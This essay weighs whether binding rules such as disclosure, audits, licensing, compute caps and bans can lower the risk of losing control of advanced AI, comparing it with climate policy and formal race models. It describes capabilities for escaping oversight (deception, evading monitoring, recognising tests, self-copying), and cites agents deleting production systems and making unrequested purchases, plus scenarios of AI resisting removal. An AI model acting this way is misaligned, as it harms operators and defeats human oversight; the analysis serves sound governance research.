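# Whether binding regulation can reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and what politics it would take

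## What loss of control is, and what a binding rule can require

The second *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a hypothesised situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the evidence on advanced AI, and drew on more than 100 experts and on a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, worried about losing control long before anyone could build such a system. The worry has returned because companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now sell general-purpose models that write software, use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. People in the field call the most capable models of the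 day frontier models, and the companies that train them frontier developers.

Governments have started to write rules for AI companies. A rule is binding if a law or treaty sets the duty and a public authority can enforce it, unlike a promise that a company can later drop. Whether binding rules can lower the risk of losing control depends first on how control would be lost, because a rule has to interrupt a specific step in that process.

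### What has to come together

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

Capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control include carrying out long plans without help, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell well short. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Part of that assessment soon became outdated. At the time, agents could reliably complete only programming tasks that take a person up to about half an hour. By December 2026 the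 strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Capability alone does no harm, so the second condition is a tendency to use it to undermine control, which researchers call a propensity. Somebody might instruct a system to do this, but the more common concern is misalignment, where the system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise by accident because developers adjust a model until it scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they meant. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators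 that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

The third condition is the deployment, meaning how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, was given a routine bug to fix. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, and the service went down for 13 hours. It could do this without deception or exceptional intelligence because it had the ability to delete a live system.

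A loss of control needs all three conditions, so a law that reliably removed any one of them would be enough to prevent it, but some are easier to legislate about than others. In a playbook from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with deployment, because nobody can yet say which capabilities matter or at what level they become dangerous, whereas an operator can already limit an agent to the permissions its task requires. The weakness of this approach is that operators must keep refusing to grant broader permissions. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to grant them, and they warn that a very advanced system might manipulate its users into doing so.

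### Degrees of loss

Many AI systems misbehave without being out of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find where writers on the subject draw the line. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate a monetary cost. They ended up distinguishing three degrees of loss of control.

The mildest form of loss of control is deviation. A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Someone has to clean up after such events, but the system is easy to stop. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage. They took that figure, adjusted for inflation, from a 2011 assessment in which US agencies decided how costly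 a cyberattack on data must be to count as a national event.

Bounded loss of control begins above that line. In one published scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of the software behind critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People pull machines offline while the system resists removal, and they slowly regain control. In strict loss of control, people never regain it, and the clearest case is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The least costly came to about $30 billion, so "loss of control" here means something far larger than a deleted database.

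The scheme is rough because Stix and colleagues define severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard it is to halt the harm), but use the same dollar estimate for both. This leaves no place for a mild harm that nobody can stop. Computer viruses show that such harms exist, since they have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, as the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. Stix and colleagues also set aside human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, because they found it too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

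Still, the degrees matter for anyone drafting a law. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers bounded and strict loss but not deviation, while some legal definitions, read literally, would cover a model that cheats on a test. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, recommends different legal obligations for each degree, on the grounds that lumping them together invites overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for large ones.

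### Losing control without a struggle

Researchers call it active loss of control when an AI system's own behaviour undermines the people in charge. Control can also be lost passively, as people and institutions come to rely on AI for decisions until they can no longer realistically take those decisions back.

Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, describe how an organisation might lose control of an AI agent. As the agent proves useful, its operators might read its output less critically, lose track of what it has already done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The researchers also sketch a scenario in which an institution's legitimately deployed agent drifts beyond its intended limits, and they judge that existing capabilities would be enough for this to happen. The work is exploratory, and they had no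 confirmed loss of control to check it against.

The distinction limits what regulation of developers can do. A duty on the company that trains a model can affect how the model behaves and who receives it. It does much less about a bank or a ministry whose staff have stopped checking the model's output. Stix and colleagues add that a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable moment when it occurred, which makes it hard to address with any rule that needs a trigger.

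### How likely experts think it is

Nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, so the evidence here consists of opinion, and opinion varies enormously.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 among people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 661 estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. A separate group of 1,321 estimated the probability that AI advances in general would cause the same outcomes, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

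The general question should have produced the higher number, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The wording most likely affected the answers, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Grace and colleagues warn about framing effects and point out that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part. The averages also don't show how widely the answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

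In more recent forecasts, the estimated risk depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Unlike the question in the 2023 survey, this one counts deaths and does not separate loss of control from other ways that AI might kill people. Some people inside the companies are far more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction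 debate breaks containment* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to the same three conditions as before: how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Those who find catastrophe implausible argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The evidence on how systems will tend to behave is inconclusive, because models have produced deceptive output in the laboratory but nobody knows whether those episodes foreshadow anything worse. On deployment, the institute's forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective mandates before deaths reached the 10% mark. A forecast that is low because it counts on such mandates is not an argument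 against regulation.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, from critics who think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Someone could accept every number above and still raise this objection.

### What a law can order, and when

In practice, the rules apply to actions a developer takes at identifiable moments, because an order to stay in control of a model would be of little use unless somebody could check compliance before the harm occurred.

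A developer first trains a frontier model, using a very large computation to set the numbers (the "weights") that determine how it behaves. In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often before any customer sees it and sometimes to do AI research. The developer then releases the model. It can still alter or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published for anyone to download.

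The table sets out the main kinds of binding rule, from lightest to strictest.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results, or file them with an authority | Usually at release; a law can extend it to training and internal deployment |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority when something has gone wrong | During internal deployment and after release |
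| Independent audit | Let outsiders test the model and inspect the safeguards around it | Before release, or before internal deployment if the law reaches that far; auditors can return later |
| Licensing | Get approval before going ahead | Before training or before release; the authority can withdraw approval later |
| Limits on training or on automated AI research | Stay under a cap on computation, or keep AI systems from doing specified work on their successors | Training and internal deployment |
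| Prohibition | Not build a given class of system at all | Before training |

Disclosure and incident reporting let outsiders see what is happening, but they don't stop anything by themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and a disclosure law makes this practice mandatory. Incident reporting, which California already requires for some events, relies on small failures coming before large ones and resembling them. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", but Bollinger and colleagues object that governance based on lessons from deployment breaks down if the loss cannot be reversed. Reporting therefore suits deviation, and perhaps bounded loss, but it cannot be the main defence against strict loss, which is irreversible.

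An audit's reliability depends on its tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it was. An audit at release also comes too late for anything that happened while the company was using the model internally.

Licensing shifts the burden to the developer, who must wait until an authority is satisfied. The authority needs a standard for refusing a licence, but Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to assess when a model is dangerous enough to warrant mandatory safeguards. A licence can set conditions on access and permissions, which would include the deployment controls that Apollo Research favours. Governments can also act without a licensing system. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend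 foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of a system on safety grounds by 2030.

Limits on training use a stand-in for whether a particular model is dangerous. This is normally a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. The stand-in is imperfect and getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation when it answers. A cap on the initial run would miss those gains. Limits on automated AI research address a different problem. If AI systems do the work of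 improving AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and they would arrive inside the company, before a rule that applies at release takes effect.

The strictest option is a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the race towards systems that far exceed human abilities, which would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Across the whole table, lighter rules need someone to work out how dangerous a model is. Stricter rules need less of that knowledge but far more verification, meaning some way for an authority or a rival state to check that nobody is cheating.

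### Lowering a risk and removing it

Whether one of these rules would make loss of control less likely is a separate question from whether it would be sufficient, meaning that it would by itself bring the risk down to a level society accepts. Seat belts, for example, are useful because they make driving less dangerous, even though they don't make it acceptably safe on their own.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. For each risk, people with relevant expertise estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This threshold is far below extinction, and most events that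 meet it would involve at most a bounded loss of control. For AI misalignment, the experts' mean estimate was about 17% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 9% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risk.

The experts expected ordinary measures to cut the danger roughly in half, but Saeri and colleagues conclude that much more would be needed. They write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and 9% is hardly different. The halving also calls for some caution, because they deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined. Each expert therefore pictured a different package of measures, which need not have included any binding rule.

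A reduced risk also accumulates. As an illustration, if the 9% risk applied to every five-year period and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years would be 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%. At 17% per period, it would be about 53%. A measure that cut the risk from 17% to 9% would be well worth having, but it would still leave a substantial risk over twenty years.

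Stix and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, and that nobody could prove in advance that it never would. If they are right, no measure can remove the risk altogether, so a sufficient measure has to mean one that keeps the risk at an accepted level for as long as the systems run. For most of the rules in the table, that takes a safeguard that works, a law that reaches everyone able to cause the harm, and compliance by all of them. A prohibition's main attraction is that it does not rely on a safeguard working, but it depends entirely on reach and compliance.

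## How the risk differs from problems solved by cutting emissions

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said the advice for climate change is easy, because "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". If he is right, lawmakers cannot copy climate policy, because they have no equivalent of an emissions target for AI.

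Hinton made the comparison again in October 2024, just after learning that he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said the obstacles to fixing the climate are political will and companies' reluctance to give up large profits. He wished he had a "simple recipe" for AI but said he did not, particularly for systems that get out of control and take over. That December, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* (2024), he said that scientists first have to agree on the cause and the fix, and then politicians have to act. With AI, he said, "we haven't finished the first thing yet".

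Hinton's recommendations have changed more than his diagnosis. Like the people calling for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought AI might threaten human existence, but he told Reuters that pausing research was "utterly unrealistic". By November 2026 he was firmly among those who want to slow AI down, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). He doesn't expect it to stop, though. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October 2026 interview, he thinks AI is already too valuable in science, medicine and education for anyone to give it up. He would rather make developers prove a frontier model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

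He also doubts that people can keep control of systems much smarter than themselves. In an interview with the American programme *Firing Line*, translated in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he dismissed an emergency off switch because such a system could talk the person holding the switch out of using it. He hopes people can build AI that cares about them the way a mother cares about her baby. He thinks this is possible, but also that hardly anyone is researching how to do it, so in late 2026 he had several proposals but no worked-out solution.

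### Why stopping emissions works

The climate remedy rests on an unusually convenient piece of physics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, found in its sixth assessment that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. As a formula:

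added warming ≈ 0.45 °C × (tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000 billion)

People emitted roughly 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. The formula gives 1.08 °C of warming for that amount, close to the 1.07 °C of human-caused warming that the IPCC estimated for the 2010s. The match is partly luck, because other greenhouse gases added warming and particles from air pollution offset some of it.

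The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds about 0.018 °C of warming. Halving emissions would cut that to 0.009 °C a year. At the current rate, emissions over 25 years would total 1,000 billion tonnes and add 0.45 °C. If they instead fell in a straight line to zero over those 25 years, they would total 500 billion tonnes and add half as much warming.

Warming rises roughly in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects offset each other. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs much of the same radiation. But the oceans and land also take up a shrinking share of emissions, so more of each tonne stays in the air. Two effects also offset each other after net emissions reach zero. The oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet slightly,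 but they are also still adjusting to the heat already trapped, which warms the surface. The temperature therefore stays about level in the following decades, to within a few tenths of a degree.

Hinton's version leaves out methane and deforestation, which governments also have to deal with. "Okay" is also generous, because the temperature stops rising but does not soon fall, and the sea keeps rising for centuries. Still, a government can choose a temperature limit and work out how much can be emitted. To hold further warming from carbon dioxide to 0.2 °C, for example, the world can emit about 440 billion tonnes more, and countries can then argue about how to divide it.

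The same arithmetic works for AI's own effect on the climate. *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (Hopkins, 2026), an opinion newsletter, attributes about 0.5% of global carbon dioxide emissions to data centres. That is 0.2 billion tonnes a year, and each year's emissions add about 0.0001 °C of warming. Nobody can make a similar calculation of the chance that a model trained in one of those data centres escapes human control.

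### Feature by feature

| Feature | Carbon dioxide and warming | Frontier AI and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Action known to be sufficient | Cut net emissions to zero, and further warming roughly stops | None for a very capable system already in use; not building it works only while nobody builds it |
| Dose and response | Tonnes emitted; about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion | Regulators can count training computation, but nobody knows how much risk a given amount adds |
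| Credit for partial effort | Half the emissions, half the added warming | Lower odds of a loss, but the loss is as large if it happens |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly a few years |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries but stops growing | People can recover from a bounded loss at great cost, and never from a strict one |
| Actors | Every country and billions of consumers, though far fewer fuel producers | A handful of frontier developers and chip makers, with more able to join as costs fall |
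| Who gains from one more unit | The emitter gets the energy; everyone shares the warming | The developer gets revenue and a lead over rivals; everyone shares the risk |
| Certainty of the harm | Scientists measure it as it happens | Experts forecast it, and disagree widely |

The row on partial effort needs some care because half-measures can help even against an all-or-nothing catastrophe, though people often assume they are worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a law stops five of the companies, the chance falls to about 10%, so in this example stopping half the companies removes nearly half the risk.

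Climate policy and AI policy differ more in what happens when the effort falls short. If countries miss an emissions target, the world warms slightly more than planned and they can try harder next year. If a rule on AI falls short, there may be no visible harm until all of it arrives at once (game theorists call this a threshold problem). Hinton said of AI, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The illustration also assumes that the five remaining companies carry on as before. If they hire the engineers and buy the chips that the other five no longer need, the risk falls by less than half.

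Falling short is more dangerous with AI because the harm could come much faster. Hopkins observes that no climate scientist could predict the end of civilisation within 18 months and be taken seriously, because oceans and ice sheets respond too slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought that a swarm of AI systems might be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. He may be wrong, but no known physical limit rules it out. Hinton told Kennedy that AI systems are close to developing their own successors without human help. If they do, the pace of development would no longer depend on how fast people work. The climate has feedbacks too, such as thawing permafrost that releases more greenhouse gas, but they are slow enough for governments to pass a law, see what it does and amend it.

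### Whether a halt is the equivalent of zero emissions

An obvious reply to Hinton is that AI does have a simple remedy, which is not to build the dangerous system. A model that nobody trains cannot escape human control, even if alignment remains unsolved.

The reply is right to the extent that both problems have a known remedy and too little will to apply it. When Hinton called a pause unrealistic in 2023, he was objecting that people would not do it, which is also what he says about the climate. He has since moved closer to the reply's position. In *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Booth (2026) reports him saying that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI.

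One weakness of a halt is that there is no agreed definition of a dangerous AI system. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so the meaning of zero emissions is clear. But researchers don't know which combination of capabilities would let a model escape control. Policymakers must therefore either halt development well short of any plausible danger, giving up many harmless systems, or risk guessing wrong about where the danger begins.

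The larger weakness is that a ban on further training does not remove such a model once it exists. An authority can order a developer to delete the copies it still controls, but it cannot track down every copy of weights that someone has published or stolen. Carbon dioxide already in the air also persists, but it only holds the temperature where it is. A model beyond its developer's control could keep acting, copy itself and help someone build a better one.

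Falling costs cause a similar problem even if nobody has built the system yet. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology and finds that the main difference is how fast they spread. Nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas the paper describes AI models as spreading cheaply once developers release the weights or the know-how gets out. As long as training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, a halt has to reach only a few sites. If better methods later let a small firm do the same training on a few racks of chips, the halt has to reach every such firm, so limits on training tend to erode.

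Both remedies also have to last, but a lapse is far more dangerous for an AI halt than for emissions cuts. If the world reached zero emissions and then returned to its old rate for a year, it would add about 0.02 °C of warming. A year's lapse in an AI halt could be long enough to train the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

Restricting general-purpose AI would also mean giving up some benefits that have no substitute. A wind farm supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions that let the Montreal Protocol succeed against ozone-destroying chemicals. Specialised AI systems could replace only part of what general-purpose models do. Waiting need not be dangerous in itself, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond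 human ability, by one year would lower the existential risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural causes such as asteroids by only 0.0001%. It finds that the delay would still lower total risk after accounting for another year of exposure to nuclear war and climate change. These are rough guesses, and the benefit of a delay depends on researchers using the year to make AI safer.

So a halt is equivalent to zero emissions only while no one has built the system, training remains expensive, and authorities can see who is doing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that humanity should keep the ability to slow or halt AI development, and ideally to verify that a halt is holding. That argument holds even if a halt would be unwise today. Governments would have to set up the monitoring and legal powers in advance, because a halt may no longer be possible by the time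 everyone agrees it is necessary.

### A problem in the hands of a few companies

Even if the remedy for AI is less certain, it might be easier to apply. Hopkins argues that stopping climate change takes cooperation from eight billion people and every government, while stopping the AI race takes agreement among a few thousand people at about five companies, most of them in one country. The hardware is concentrated too. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs for the most advanced ones.

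The contrast with climate change is weaker than Hopkins makes it. Governments can cut emissions without policing eight billion consumers, by taxing or limiting coal, oil and gas where companies extract or import them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hopkins, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, moves faster and has more immediate consequences for competition. Both descriptions can be true at different stages. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but many can use one, modify one with published weights, or build a model equivalent to last year's frontier.

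Having only a few AI companies doesn't guarantee restraint, because each can gain by getting ahead of the others. A tonne of coal is worth about the same to a power station whatever its competitors burn, but a slightly better AI model is worth much more if it is the best on the market. When one company holds back, the others therefore have more to gain by continuing. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but one that pauses alone risks falling behind.

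The companies seem to understand this. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. In July 2026, Scribner says, both supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Hopkins reports that in September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all publicly asked for a slowdown, and could think of no other threat to civilisation whose makers had asked someone to stop them.

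An enforceable duty on every competitor removes the penalty for holding back, and there are so few competitors that a government can watch them all. This is probably the best argument for a binding rule that the comparison with emissions provides. But a national law removes the penalty only among domestic competitors. Anthropic argues for continuing to develop advanced AI because China might otherwise get there first, an argument Hinton told Kennedy he did not find convincing. A government that does find it convincing will hesitate to bind its own companies, however few they are.

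### A measured harm and a forecast one

Critics can use Hinton's comparison against him. Scientists measure global warming with thermometers and tide gauges, whereas a catastrophic loss of control of AI is a prediction, and many of the people making it work in the industry. Hopkins raises this objection to his own argument and concludes that AI is more urgent but climate change is more certain. Constantin quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as saying that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades is "not grounded on science".

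Huang has a point about the number. Days after Constantin's article, the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted Hinton as giving a 1% chance that AI will destroy us. Hinton may have had a different period or outcome in mind, but one expert's figures that differ by a factor of ten or more are not measurements. By contrast, the top of the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne emitted is only about 2.3 times the bottom.

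Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because a society can't try another future the way a passenger can wait for the next bus. But most people would refuse the bus at 1% as well. Whether the risk is 1% or 20% matters a great deal for how much a society should give up to avoid it, but much less for whether it should do anything.

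Governments have acted on forecasts before. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC expected scientists to need a decade or more to detect human-caused warming unequivocally in the temperature record. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 anyway. They had a physical theory that each new year of temperatures could confirm or undermine, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

Some AI forecasts can be tested. According to Booth, Hinton expects that AI could trigger a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. His judgment will look worse if no such incident happens. If one does, governments will have a serious accident to learn from, but they will still have no measured relationship between a blackout and a permanent loss of control.

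### Quantity targets, safety standards and bans

A quantity target suits carbon dioxide because the harm depends on total emissions, which governments can measure. Every tonne counts the same, and any reduction helps. The closest equivalent for AI is a cap on training computation, which governments can also measure, but no one can convert a cap into a probability of losing control the way climate scientists convert tonnes into degrees of warming. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which developers a rule covers than as a target that would make their systems safe.

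Hinton now favours a safety standard, which applies to the danger itself. He compares AI with medicines, but medicines are easier to test safely. A drug company gives measured doses to volunteers and stops if they fall ill, so a failed trial harms few people and gives the regulator useful evidence. The only conclusive trial of a very capable AI system may be the deployment that everyone is worried about. A standard can still require the precautions engineers understand, and can be improved as they learn more. In October 2026 Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of hacking, and to record every failure of containment, as Constantin reports. Those records would begin to give AI policy the kind of data climate policy already has. Hinton also proposed to Nobel Prize Outreach that governments force the big companies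 to spend far more of their resources on safety research, which would add to that data. Research is useful to climate policy too, but policymakers already know what would stop the warming.

A ban on building an advanced AI system doesn't require a working safeguard, but it has to start before the system exists, cover everyone who could build it, and last as long as building it would be dangerous.

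In practice, the difference between a standard and a ban may depend on who has the burden of proof. If a developer may go ahead unless the authority proves danger, the developer can proceed when nobody knows whether the system is safe, and the rule is much weaker than it looks. If the developer must first prove safety and nobody yet knows how, the standard works as a ban until somebody finds out. Lawmakers would then not have to define the dangerous system in advance, although they would still need a threshold for who has to apply. Timing would matter just as much, because if the authority can refuse permission only at release, a finished model already exists and could be stolen.

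## When rules lower the risk and when they could raise it: formal models

Researchers use formal models to study how regulation would affect the AI race because they can't run the race both with and without it. In these models, each developer has a few choices, every outcome has a value, and researchers work out what developers would do if each acted in its own interest. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the numerical results are not forecasts. The models are more useful for showing whether a rule would raise or lower the risk, and what would have to change to reverse that effect.

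### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone. The model uses the term "enmity" for how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

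Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it is more likely to win, and winning matters more to it the greater the enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With ten teams that happens only one time in ten, so the team gives it little weight. The two effects balance when

safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

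where µ measures how widely capability varies between teams, and safety cannot go above 1. Each extra competitor therefore lowers everyone's safety.

Knowledge of rivals usually makes things worse. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks if they are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its margin, and with a rival close behind it cuts precautions to stay in front. Putting µ = 2 and an enmity of 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

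| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The rule about competitors has an exception when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

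The paper has no regulator, but one is easy to add. When the five teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives the 60% chance of disaster in the table. If a law set a minimum of 0.8, every team would still prefer a lower level but could not choose one. Each would keep its one-in-five chance of winning, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would double. A company can therefore sincerely ask for such a rule even if following it alone would be against its interests.

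If the law exempts one of the five teams, then under the same equations that team chooses a safety level of about 0.6 and wins about 30% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is then 26%, so the law keeps most of its benefit. The exempt team is also safer than it was without any law, because its rivals have stopped cutting corners and it can compete while taking less risk. These results assume that an authority can measure safety, which may be the hardest part in practice.

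### Knowing that a rival has stopped

Disclosure can make a race more dangerous if it shows a firm that its rival is close behind, but it can be reassuring if it shows that the rival has kept to a limit. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A law could try to provide reassurance without revealing how close rivals are by having companies file capability results in confidence while the authority publishes whether they have complied.

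Faster detection isn't always better, though, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. Firms race when the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and a rule might need to do little more than convince each firm that the other will hold back. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival notices. This is a reason to extend reporting duties to internal deployment.

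Under other assumptions, such as those in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), winning is so valuable that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether fear of catastrophe would restrain the companies.

### Models that include a regulator

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should step in. In their model, developers work through a series of rounds towards a large final prize. A safe developer pays for precautions in each round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves faster, but it risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and it earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

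When the prize is close, the result depends on the risk of a setback. Suppose unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. If the risk is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%, developers as a group do better if all are unsafe, because they reach the prize sooner. Above 33%, they would all do better if everyone were safe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so the unsafe strategy still spreads at any risk below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Developers choose safety without being required to only when the risk is higher than that.

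In the model, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range it lowers welfare by delaying the prize, and above it regulation has no effect because developers choose safety on their own. With more competitors, the range extends upwards until developers no longer do so at any level of risk. When the prize is a long way off, the advice can reverse, because developers may be too cautious and society would gain if they took more risks.

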